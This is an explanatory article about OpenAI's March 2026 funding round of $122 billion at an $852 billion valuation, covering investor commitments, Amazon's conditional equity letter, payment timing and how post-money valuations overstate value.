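# OpenAI's $122 billion funding round of March 2026 and its $852 billion valuation

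## Background: OpenAI and how it raised money before 2026

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops large AI models and sells access to them, most visibly through ChatGPT, a chatbot it launched in late 2022. On 31 March 2026 it closed a funding round in which investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised about nine tenths of the money.

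### What OpenAI sells and why it needs capital

OpenAI sells to consumers and businesses. Most people use ChatGPT for free, and some pay for a subscription. Companies buy versions for their staff, and software developers pay to connect their own programs to OpenAI's models through an API. Programmers use Codex, a tool that writes and edits software. In its announcement of 31 March, OpenAI (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, and that businesses brought in more than 40% of revenue. So roughly one weekly user in eighteen pays for a subscription, while all of them use computing power.

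Computing power, or compute, is the main reason OpenAI needs so much capital. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, and they pay for this before the model has earned anything. The finished model then needs chips for every answer it gives, a stage known as inference. The French company Mistral, for example, borrowed $830 million to support a data centre it is building near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts of power, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). That is about $60,000 of debt per chip. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), the February announcement of the round, mentions five gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, more than a hundred times the power of the Paris site. OpenAI's sales could not cover spending on that scale. The company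 was taking in $2 billion a month by March 2026, but it was still burning cash and had yet to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026).

### The company that investors bought into

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Backers pledged $1 billion in donations at the start but had given only around $130 million by 2019, according to Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank*. That year OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money, and Microsoft began investing.

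For some years, investors in the subsidiary held investments more complicated than shares. In March 2025, for example, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to buy "convertible interest rights", which would become preferred shares in a new company only if OpenAI first changed how its owners divided the profits.

OpenAI completed that reorganisation, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and kept control, chiefly through its right to appoint the company's directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the change followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California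 and Delaware, and that OpenAI altered its plans as a result. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board years earlier, had sued to stop the reorganisation.

For new investors, the most important change was that every owner now held ordinary corporate stock, whose value rises and falls with the company's. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings on completion as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and Microsoft's at about $135 billion. Both figures imply a value of $500 billion for the whole company, the same valuation at which employees had sold shares earlier that month.

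Microsoft had by then put in more than $13 billion and was also OpenAI's main supplier of cloud computing. In the October agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI, according to a notice the two companies issued jointly (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) described this more broadly, as the end of Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services and to go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The two companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026, four weeks after the funding round closed, and Microsoft remained the primary cloud partner, according to OpenAI (2026).

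### How a private company sells shares

A private company's shares have no stock-market price, so the company and its investors negotiate one. For example, an investor might agree to pay $10 a share for new shares in a company that has 8 million. That count should include shares that have not been issued but that somebody has a right to, such as those employees can buy with stock options. Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) calls this total the fully diluted capitalisation. Multiplying the price by the number of shares before the investment, as the law firm Perkins Coie does in its worked example, gives a pre-money valuation of $80 million. If the company then issues 2 million new shares to the investor for $20 million, there are 10 million shares at $10 each, so the post-money valuation is $100 million and the investor owns 20%.

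Pre-money and post-money valuations are easy to confuse, and the mistake is expensive. If the $80 million were the post-money valuation, the old shares would be worth only $60 million and the same $20 million would buy 25% of the company. The staff glossary of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales, illustrates the difference with smaller sums (SEC (2024)).

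Selling new shares reduces the percentage of a company that existing shareholders own, which is called dilution. If a company with 8 million shares sells 2 million new ones, a founder with 4 million shares goes from owning 50% to 40%, although her shares are worth $40 million before and after. Recent funding rounds diluted Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which would otherwise have been 32.5% in October 2025.

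Investors in a round usually buy preferred stock, while founders and employees typically hold common stock. The most important difference is the liquidation preference, a right to be paid first if the company is sold or wound up. If the investor's 2 million shares carry a "1x" preference, the investor is entitled to get back the $20 million invested before common stockholders receive anything. In a $50 million sale, a plain 20% share would be worth $10 million, but with the preference the investor receives $20 million and the common stockholders divide the remaining $30 million. In a $200 million sale, the investor does better by converting to common stock and taking 20%, or $40 million. The preference is therefore worth most when the company sells for a low price. According to the SEC glossary, preferred stock can also carry rights to dividends, some voting rights, and protection against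 dilution by later share sales.

SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes preferred shares with a 1x preference that automatically convert to common stock if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange. In the 2026 round, OpenAI sold Series C preferred stock. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the contract Amazon filed with the regulator, includes a clause that adjusts the terms in the buyer's favour if OpenAI later issues shares in ways that dilute that class.

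In all of these cases the company creates new shares and keeps the money. In a secondary sale, shareholders sell shares they already own. If an early employee of the invented company sells 500,000 shares to a fund at $10 each, she receives $5 million and the company receives nothing. The number of shares stays at 10 million, so the pre-money and post-money values are the same. Startups arrange such sales mostly to let staff turn some of their pay into cash.

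### The earlier rounds

OpenAI held two funding rounds and one large secondary sale in the eighteen months before the 2026 round. It announced the first round in *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024). The venture capital firm Thrive Capital led that round with $1.3 billion, according to a Bloomberg report in ITPro Today's *OpenAI Raises $6.6 Billion in Funds at $157 Billion Value* (2024). Microsoft added about $750 million. OpenAI announced the second round in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025). The research firm PitchBook ranked it as the largest funding round up to that time, Fortune (2025) reported. The secondary sale followed that autumn, and its figures come from an unnamed person cited in Ghaffary's *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (2025).

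| Date | Who sold | Amount | Valuation | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion post-money | Thrive Capital, Microsoft |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion announced, $41 billion in the end | $300 billion post-money | SoftBank and co-investors |
| October 2025 | Current and former employees | About $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price |

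The first and last rows show the same sum, but only the first deal raised cash for OpenAI. Ghaffary cautions that a valuation from a secondary sale is separate from the one a company sets in a new funding round. OpenAI had allowed employees to sell more than $10 billion in shares, but they sold less than the limit. Ghaffary's source suggested that this might show confidence in the company's future. That is possible, but the source was close to the deal and had reason to see it that way.

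The $40 billion also arrived in stages. SoftBank agreed to a pre-money valuation of $260 billion and to two payments: $10 billion in April 2025, and up to $30 billion in December if OpenAI had completed its recapitalisation. Otherwise the second payment would fall to $10 billion. Half of the $40 billion therefore depended on a legal reorganisation that two state attorneys general were still examining. OpenAI met the condition in October. By 26 December SoftBank had paid $30 billion and other investors $11 billion, and SoftBank owned about 11% of the company, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

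### The round of 2026

Talks about the next round began before that last payment arrived. On 17 December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported preliminary discussions about raising as much as $100 billion at a valuation of around $750 billion. OpenAI had raised a little over $60 billion from investors until then. Amazon, which had never invested in the company, was discussing a stake of about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Mulls Funding at $750 Billion Value, Information Says* (2025).

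A day later, the Wall Street Journal put the valuation at up to $830 billion and the target date at the end of March, according to *OpenAI In Talks To Raise $100Bn To Take Valuation To $830Bn* (Ranasinghe, 2025). If the $830 billion was post-money, subtracting the $100 billion raise gives $730 billion, the same pre-money valuation that the parties signed ten weeks later, so the price may have been largely settled before most of the investors had committed.

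By late January 2026, OpenAI was discussing a combined investment of up to $60 billion from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, and SoftBank was considering another $30 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft Said To Circle Mega Fundraising Round* (2026). SoftBank's board approved its investment on 20 February, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

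On 27 February OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Amazon's share had grown to $50 billion, five times the sum under discussion in December, and Nvidia and SoftBank took $30 billion each. OpenAI said it expected financial investors to join later. They brought the total to $122 billion by 31 March, when the company announced that the round had closed at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The March announcement thus completed the February round at the same pre-money valuation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) called it OpenAI's largest round by far, and reported that $35 billion of Amazon's money would come only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone.

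OpenAI named the following investors:

| Role in the round | Investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic partners that anchored the round | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | $50 billion, $30 billion and $30 billion |
| Continuing partner | Microsoft | Undisclosed |
| Co-leads alongside SoftBank | Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, TPG, accounts advised by T. Rowe Price | Undisclosed |
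| Other institutions | Thrive Capital, Dragoneer, Sequoia Capital, Coatue, Insight Partners, Altimeter, Sound Ventures, Goanna Capital, D1 Capital Partners, Appaloosa, BlackRock (affiliated funds), Blackstone, Fidelity, ARK Invest, Sands Capital, Winslow Capital, The Paragon Group, Temasek, UC Investments | Undisclosed |
| Individuals, through banks | Unnamed | Over $3 billion |

The round was highly concentrated despite its long list of investors. The three anchor investors accounted for $110 billion and individuals for $3 billion, leaving at most about $9 billion for Microsoft, the five other co-leads and nineteen further institutions combined. Thrive Capital, which had led the October 2024 round, was one of the nineteen.

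## What "$122 billion in committed capital" meant

OpenAI described the $122 billion as committed capital, meaning money that investors have agreed by contract to pay but may not have paid yet. Private investment funds use the phrase similarly, for money that their investors promise at the start and pay when the fund's manager asks for it. When OpenAI closed the round on 31 March 2026, at least $55 billion of the $122 billion was not yet due. SoftBank was to pay $20 billion of that in July and October. Amazon had to pay the other $35 billion only if OpenAI reached a secret milestone or prepared to list its shares, though it could choose to pay sooner.

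### Commitments, cash, letters of intent and credit lines

OpenAI cannot spend committed capital until the investor pays, and the investor does not normally get its shares before then either. Under Amazon's contract, OpenAI issues new shares at each payment, so on 31 March Amazon owned the shares it had already bought and had a right to buy more.

Some commitments are also much firmer than others. Suppose one investor signs a contract to pay $10 billion on 1 July, and another signs one to pay $10 billion if the company goes public. Both sums count as committed capital from the day of signing, so the company can announce a total of $20 billion. But it can plan its summer spending only around the first $10 billion, because the second investor may never have to pay.

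A letter of intent is weaker than either contract because it records a deal that two parties hope to make and usually doesn't oblige them to complete it. Nvidia's earlier plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which the companies abandoned, rested on a letter of intent. In February 2026, Amazon and SoftBank signed definitive agreements, which a court can enforce.

The $122 billion does not include OpenAI's credit facility of about $4.7 billion, which was undrawn at the time of the round. Under a credit facility, a bank promises to lend when the company asks, and the company repays with interest. The bank gets no shares, so drawing on the facility would give OpenAI more cash and more debt without changing the percentages its shareholders own.

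### Amazon's commitment letter

Amazon promised its $50 billion in two parts. It agreed to buy $15.0 billion of Series C preferred stock on 31 March, subject to closing conditions, according to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that listed American companies file after major events. A separate equity commitment letter, dated 27 February, covers a further $35.0 billion. The exact figure is $34,999,999,447.98 because the share price did not divide evenly into $35 billion, as the technology news site GeekWire pointed out.

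The buyer named in the letter is a subsidiary, Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC. A subsidiary may have little money of its own, so the parent company, Amazon.com, Inc., also signed and guaranteed that it would pay if the subsidiary didn't.

Under the letter that Amazon filed, any of these events could lead to a purchase:

| Event | How much Amazon buys | When Amazon pays |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon chooses to buy, at any time before a listing | All or any part of the remaining shares | On the sixth business day after it notifies OpenAI |
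| A "Mandatory Funding Event", which the public copy does not define | All the remaining shares | Five business days after OpenAI notifies it |
| OpenAI gives notice that it plans to list | All the remaining shares | Four weeks after the notice, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its S-1, whichever is later |

The right to choose was valuable because the letter fixed the price. Amazon could still buy at the February price if OpenAI's shares doubled in value. If they fell, Amazon could wait, and it would never have to buy if OpenAI neither reached the milestone nor listed before the deadline. Until OpenAI did one of those things, the letter worked much like a call option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price before a certain date. The events in the other two rows protected OpenAI, since either one would oblige Amazon to buy.

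The terms for a listing were designed to bring in Amazon's money before the shares began trading. OpenAI had to notify Amazon at least six weeks before it expected to list, and after filing a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the SEC before listing. For example, to list on 1 December 2026, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 20 October. If it gave notice that day and filed the S-1 publicly on 2 November, five business days after the filing would be 9 November and four weeks after the notice would be 17 November. Amazon would have paid on the later date, two weeks before trading began. If the purchase slipped past the listing, Amazon would receive common stock instead of preferred, at the same effective price.

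Even after a milestone or a listing notice, Amazon did not have to pay unless several closing conditions were met. OpenAI's statements about itself in the main purchase agreement had to remain substantially true, and OpenAI had to have kept its promises to Amazon. Its chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify both. OpenAI could not be in bankruptcy proceedings or have signed an agreement to sell itself. Certain regulators had to have approved the purchase, and no law or court order could forbid it. Amazon could waive any of these conditions.

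The ban on a sale shows how much the terms favoured Amazon. If OpenAI signed a takeover agreement, Amazon would no longer have to buy the shares, but it could waive the condition and buy them anyway until two business days before the takeover closed. It could therefore choose to buy only if the bidder was offering more than the February price.

Some of the conditions are blank in the public copy. Amazon removed the list of regulatory approvals, two conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements", and the definition of a "Specified Event". The rule it used allows a company to leave out terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential, but these terms could decide whether the $35 billion is paid.

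The rest of the letter shows that a Specified Event can start and stop, and that OpenAI must tell Amazon promptly when either happens. If a Specified Event is blocking the purchase on the day Amazon is due to pay, Amazon's payment is postponed until five business days after the event ends. If a Specified Event began before a listing and is still going on 12 months after the listing, the whole commitment lapses.

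The commitment would otherwise end on 31 December 2028, or sooner if either side validly terminated the joint collaboration agreement. That contract, signed on the same day, makes services using OpenAI's models available to Amazon and on its cloud. It is not public, so, as GeekWire noted, outsiders cannot tell what would end it. OpenAI could have lost the remaining investment in a dispute over that contract, even if its business was doing well.

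If either company broke the letter's terms, the other could ask a Delaware court to order it to complete the sale, and could also claim damages. Those damages were capped at the part of the $35 billion Amazon had not yet paid, except in cases of intentional fraud or wilful misconduct.

### Was the secret milestone AGI?

Many press reports described the condition for the $35 billion as "an IPO or AGI". The Information reported in February that the conditions could include a public listing or achieving AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Other reports presented these conditions as definite. *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI*, published by Tom's Hardware, described the trigger as "an IPO or AGI breakthrough" and said the investment would stay at $15 billion until one of them happened.

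The letter supports only the first half of that claim, since a planned listing did oblige Amazon to pay. Amazon told the SEC only that it would also have to pay if OpenAI met "specified milestones". The public copy of the letter omits their definition, so they could be technical, commercial or both. James was also wrong about the $15 billion, because Amazon could choose to buy more shares at any time.

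There are reasons to doubt that the milestone was AGI, at least in its usual loose sense. OpenAI had to report the event within two business days, so both companies needed to be able to tell when it had happened. People disagree widely about what would count as AGI, although lawyers could have written a narrower test into the contract. Amazon also said in its press release announcing the deal that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". It would be unlikely to write that about an event that might be years away, but it may have been thinking of a listing.

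Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to denying the claim when he told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, like Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, which was to last until that point. His remark doesn't rule out a clause that made Amazon pay $35 billion once AGI was reached, because such a clause would not stop the deal.

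By August the Financial Times was describing the condition as a major technological breakthrough in AI, according to 张's summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. This is close to the "technological milestone" that Bloomberg reported in March. The money probably depended on a listing or on undisclosed milestones, which reporters understood to be technological.

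### How Amazon paid

Amazon paid the first $15.0 billion on schedule. Its first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), records the purchase as complete by 31 March. The report's cash-flow statement shows a net outflow of $15.4 billion for acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar items, so Amazon had paid cash and not just recorded a contract.

Amazon invested the rest more than two years before the letter's deadline. In its next quarterly report, on 31 July, it disclosed that it had invested another $13.7 billion between April and June and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS. Its total by the end of June was $28.7 billion, as 钛媒体's *亚马逊：第二季度向OpenAI的C轮优先股投资137亿美元，上半年累计287亿美元* also reported. According to 张, the Financial Times dated the last payment to the final week of July. OpenAI thus had all $50 billion about five months after signing the letter.

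OpenAI had not gone public by then, and Amazon did not say in its report why it paid. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had not reached the technological milestone either. If so, Amazon must have used its right to buy early.

The size of the payments fits this explanation. A Mandatory Funding Event would normally have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, while a voluntary purchase could cover "any portion" of them. Amazon paid in at least two parts. But if the law allowed Amazon to buy some of the shares and not yet the rest, a Mandatory Funding Event required it to buy those first and the others later. Slow regulatory approval of the full purchase could therefore have produced the same split.

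Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their cloud contract in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action on the grounds that OpenAI's deal with Amazon might break Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, and the new terms removed that obstacle.

The dates fit this explanation. OpenAI and Microsoft signed their amendment on 27 April, and Amazon made its first extra payment in the quarter that ended on 30 June. The letter's conditions on court orders, commercial agreements and Specified Events could all have covered a dispute with Microsoft, but the blanks in the letter make this impossible to check. The explanation does not fully account for the timing, because the price was fixed until the end of 2028 and Amazon could have waited to see how OpenAI's value changed. Perhaps Amazon wanted to protect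 its business relationship with OpenAI, or to own the shares before anything could end the letter.

Amazon spent all $50 billion on preferred stock. The shares will convert to common stock if OpenAI goes public, and Amazon expects it would then face a lock-up period before it could sell them, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*.

### SoftBank's three tranches

SoftBank's commitment was simpler. On 27 February it agreed to invest $30 billion in three $10 billion tranches, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. SoftBank listed only "customary closing conditions", and OpenAI did not have to reach a milestone first. All three tranches used the same pre-money valuation. If OpenAI had gone public during the summer, SoftBank might have had to pay the later tranches early.

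These terms gave OpenAI more certainty than the 2025 round, half of which had depended on its legal reorganisation. In 2026 OpenAI mainly had to wait for the scheduled payment dates.

SoftBank kept to the schedule, using borrowed money for at least the first two tranches. It announced those tranches in *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). On 1 October it announced that it had paid the last $10 billion, according to 界面's *软银完成对OpenAI追加投资最后一笔100亿美元，累计投资达646亿美元* (2026). SoftBank confirmed all three dates in its November results, according to 财闻's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). By then it had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI since September 2024.

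The dates are in Japan time, which makes it slightly harder to tell how much cash had arrived by a given date. Japan is 16 hours ahead of San Francisco in spring and summer. If SoftBank sent the first tranche on the morning of 1 April in Tokyo, it was still 31 March, the day the round closed, at OpenAI's headquarters. Likewise, a tranche sent on the morning of 1 July in Tokyo would fall on 30 June in San Francisco, the last day of the second quarter.

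### When Nvidia paid

The timing of Nvidia's $30 billion payment is harder to establish, because its accounts put only loose limits on how much it could have paid by certain dates.

Nvidia spent $18.6 billion on "non-marketable securities", mostly stakes in private companies, in the quarter that ended on 26 April, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). It therefore cannot have paid the full $30 billion in cash by that date, almost four weeks after OpenAI announced that the round had closed. Nvidia had spent only $0.6 billion on such securities in the same quarter of 2025, so it clearly made at least one very large investment in early 2026. It may have paid OpenAI part of the $30 billion, but the total covers all the companies and does not show how much went to each.

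Nvidia's report for the following quarter is consistent with full payment by the summer but doesn't prove it. Its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) shows net additions of $31.0 billion to its private holdings in the six months to 26 July. If $30 billion of that went to OpenAI, only about $1 billion was left for all other private companies, roughly what Nvidia had added to all its private holdings in the same six months of 2025. But Nvidia was investing far more widely by 2026, so it seems more likely that it still owed some of the money at the end of July, or that it had paid OpenAI partly in something other than cash.

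### The remaining $12 billion

The smaller investors committed about $12 billion in total. OpenAI published the share that came from individuals, but not how much of the other $9 billion or so came from Microsoft and each of the 24 named institutions.

Microsoft was not part of the round on 27 February, although CNBC reported that it had an option to take part, according to GeekWire. By 31 March, OpenAI named it as a participant. Microsoft presumably contributed much less than $9 billion, since that sum also had to include money from two dozen other institutions. That would be a modest addition to the more than $13 billion it had already invested.

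Financial investors usually pay when a round closes, so most of the $12 billion probably reached OpenAI around 31 March. But OpenAI announced only the amount committed, not how much it had received.

### How much cash had arrived

The table adds up the payments with known dates. Each column gives the total up to that day, with SoftBank's tranches in Japan time.

| Investor | Committed | By 31 March 2026 | By 30 June 2026 | By 1 October 2026 |
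|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50.0 billion | $15.0 billion | $28.7 billion | $50.0 billion |
| SoftBank | $30.0 billion | None (possibly $10.0 billion in California time) | $10.0 billion (possibly $20.0 billion in California time) | $30.0 billion |
| Nvidia | $30.0 billion | Unknown, at most $18.6 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Individuals, Microsoft and other institutions | About $12 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
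| Total with known dates | $122 billion | $15.0 billion | $38.7 billion | $80.0 billion |

The $15.0 billion in the first column is a minimum, and OpenAI almost certainly had more than that when it closed the round. The most it could have received by the day it announced the total is about $56 billion, less than half of the $122 billion. It would have had that much only if SoftBank's first tranche arrived on 31 March, California time, all the smaller investors had paid in full, and Nvidia had spent its whole $18.6 billion on OpenAI in the first two thirds of its quarter.

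By 1 October, OpenAI had received at least $80 billion, about two thirds of the total. Nvidia had committed $30 billion of the remaining $42 billion, and smaller investors had committed $12 billion. OpenAI may have received that money too, since the payment dates are missing and no investor is reported to have failed to pay.

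## How the $852 billion valuation was reached

The $852 billion is the sum of the $730 billion pre-money valuation and the $122 billion that investors committed. In February the total was $840 billion, based on the same pre-money valuation and $110 billion in commitments. Smaller investors then added $12 billion at the February price, so the value of OpenAI's existing shares in the round did not change between 27 February and 31 March.

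In February, The Information reported that OpenAI expected another $10 billion from financial investors by the end of March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026). That would have brought the post-money valuation to $850 billion. If those investors had put in $50 billion at the same price, the post-money valuation would have been $890 billion, even though investors' estimate of what the business was worth before the new money would have been the same.

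OpenAI's valuation rose 70% from October 2025, when employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion, to $852 billion in March 2026. The later figure includes the $122 billion raised in the round. Without that money, the valuation rose 46%, to $730 billion, and part of that rise may reflect the $22.5 billion that SoftBank paid in December.

The $852 billion also includes money OpenAI had not yet received. OpenAI could have received at most about $56 billion by 31 March, so a post-money valuation counting only that cash would have been no higher than $786 billion.

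### The price of one share

OpenAI did not announce a share price, but Amazon's commitment letter gives the two numbers needed to work it out. Amazon agreed to pay $34,999,999,447.98 for 50,895,254 shares of Series C preferred stock:

$34,999,999,447.98 ÷ 50,895,254 = $687.6869, or about $687.69 a share

The letter also lists the 21,812,252 shares that Amazon was to buy first. At $687.6869 each, they cost almost exactly $15 billion, so Amazon paid the same price in both parts of its investment.

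Dividing the other sums by this price gives the number of shares they represent:

| | Value | Shares | Percentage after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI before the round | $730 billion | 1,061.5 million | 85.7% |
| All investors in the round | $122 billion | 177.4 million | 14.3% |
| Amazon's part of the round | $50 billion | 72.7 million | 5.9% |
| OpenAI after the round | $852 billion | 1,238.9 million | 100% |

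These figures assume that every investor paid Amazon's price and eventually paid in full. They also assume that OpenAI reached $730 billion by multiplying that price by its fully diluted share count, with each Series C share counted as one share. OpenAI has not published the count or said which options and warrants it includes. For example, the OpenAI Foundation holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price is above a set level when the warrant expires after 15 years. OpenAI says the warrant does not dilute other owners today, so it is probably not in the count.

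SoftBank's expected stake is roughly consistent with the $852 billion valuation. SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI before the round, which dilution would reduce to 9.4%. At that valuation, its new $30 billion investment would add 3.5%, for a total of 12.9%, close to the 13% or so that SoftBank expected to own.

An unverified list conflicts with the share count. The VC Corner, a newsletter, published what it described as a leaked list of OpenAI's shareholders, in which the Foundation has 2.6 billion shares, more than twice the total in the table. But OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion in February, which is about 262 million shares at $687.69 each, almost exactly a tenth of the leaked number. The list could be wrong, or it could count smaller units, for instance if one Series C share converts into ten common shares. If it counts smaller units, the percentages and dollar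 values above would stay the same.

### Why a post-money valuation is not a market value

Most listed companies have one main class of shares, so multiplying the market price by the number of shares gives a reasonable value for the company. A post-money valuation uses the same formula for a company whose shares carry different rights. It applies the price of the newest shares, which usually have the best protection, to all the others.

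If a buyer acquired OpenAI for $400 billion, and only the Series C shares had a standard 1x liquidation preference, the Series C investors would get back their $122 billion, or $687.69 a share. The other shareholders would divide the remaining $278 billion and get about $262 a share. If OpenAI instead listed at $400 billion and all the preferred stock converted, every share would be worth about $323. A Series C share is therefore worth more than a common share, because it would get more in the acquisition and the same in the listing, but the $852 billion valuation counts both at $687.69.

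Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, tried to measure this effect. They studied 135 American "unicorns", meaning private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. For a new investor with standard preferred stock, they wrote the payoff from a sale as:

payoff = the larger of (I ÷ P) × X and min(I, X)

Here I is the investment, P the post-money valuation and X the price at which the company is eventually sold. The first term is what the investor gets by converting to common stock. The second is the preference, which returns the investment, or the whole sale price if that is less. Gornall and Strebulaev adapted the formula to each company's actual terms and modelled many possible values of X, with an average of four years until the sale. They then solved for the present value of the company at which the new investors' discounted expected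 payoff equalled what they had paid, and called this the fair value.

Every post-money valuation in the sample was above the company's fair value. In the final version of the paper, Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that the valuations were 48% too high on average, and 65 of the 135 companies had a fair value below $1 billion.

The paper's main example is the payments company Square, which sold shares at $15.46 in October 2014. Multiplying that price by Square's 388 million shares gave a valuation of $6 billion, but the paper's model gave $2.2 billion. Square had promised the new investors at least $18.56 a share if it went public. When it listed a year later at $9 a share, it had to give them $93 million of extra shares.

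The size of the excess depends heavily on the terms. Gornall and Strebulaev showed this with an invented company that raises $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion:

| Terms of the new shares | Post-money valuation above fair value by |
|---|---|
| 1x preference, automatic conversion in any listing | 30% |
| The same terms, but the company raises $400 million | 14% |
| Payment before all earlier investors | 36% |
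| Money back guaranteed in a listing | 56% |
| 2x preference | 94% |

### How far the criticism applies to OpenAI

Nobody outside the deal can run this model on OpenAI properly, because the full terms of the Series C stock are not public. Some known facts suggest a smaller excess than the average unicorn's. The excess shrinks as the new investors' stake grows, and OpenAI's new investors bought 14.3% of the company, compared with 10% in the first row of the table.

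The way the shares convert probably matters more. SoftBank's preferred shares convert automatically to common stock if OpenAI lists, and they then lose their liquidation preference. Gornall and Strebulaev assume that any company worth more than $100 billion at exit will list. On that assumption, a plain 1x preference would help OpenAI's investors only if the company lost about 88% of its value. The assumption is a little too strong, since a larger company could buy a struggling OpenAI for $200 billion, but a takeover of that size would be unusual.

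OpenAI also had a simpler share structure than most unicorns, which had eight classes of shares on average. After its reorganisation in October 2025, OpenAI said that all its owners held "the same type of traditional stock". This statement described their financial rights better than their voting rights, because an agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) mentions separate Class N and Class B common stock. OpenAI also made the statement before it created the Series C shares.

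Anti-dilution protection could raise the excess again. Preferred stock has a conversion price, which determines how many common shares the investor gets for each preferred share. Amazon's letter says this price can change under the certificate that sets out the Series C terms. Under the letter, if other Series C holders get an adjustment because OpenAI issues dilutive shares, Amazon gets the same one, even on shares it has not bought yet. But the letter does not specify what would trigger an adjustment or how large it would be, and Amazon did not attach the certificate.

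The difference could be large. Suppose OpenAI later raised $50 billion at $500 a share, by selling 100 million new shares. Many companies use a weighted-average formula:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number the buyers would have received for the same money at the old price, and C is the number they actually received. If A is 1,238.9 million, B is 72.7 million and C is 100 million, the conversion price falls from $687.69 to about $673.67. Amazon's 72.7 million preferred shares would then convert into 74.2 million common shares. Under a harsher clause called a full ratchet, the conversion price would fall to $500 and Amazon would get 100 million common shares.

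Companies usually sell new shares when they list, so either clause might also protect investors if OpenAI went public below $687.69 a share, unless the certificate excludes listings. The size of the liquidation preference and its rank against earlier investors' claims are also unknown. If the terms are plain, the excess is probably well below the 48% average, but a guarantee like Square's would make it much larger.

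Amazon got the right to buy most of its shares later, as well as a commercial partnership with OpenAI. Both were valuable, so it may have accepted a higher share price than an investor who got only the shares would have.

### The valuation compared with revenue

The $852 billion valuation was roughly 65 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. By March the company was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualised, which lowers the multiple to about 36. The $852 billion includes the cash from the round. Investors valued the business without that cash at $730 billion, or about 30 times annualised revenue.

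The closest rival was Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its latest valuation was $380 billion, and its annualised revenue reached $30 billion at the end of March, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic overstated this revenue figure by about $8 billion because it counted money that went to its cloud partners. A person close to Anthropic defended the method, saying that Anthropic is the seller and the cloud companies only distribute its product.

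| Company and valuation | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $852 billion | About $13 billion in 2025 | 65 |
| OpenAI, $852 billion | $24 billion annualised, March 2026 | 36 |
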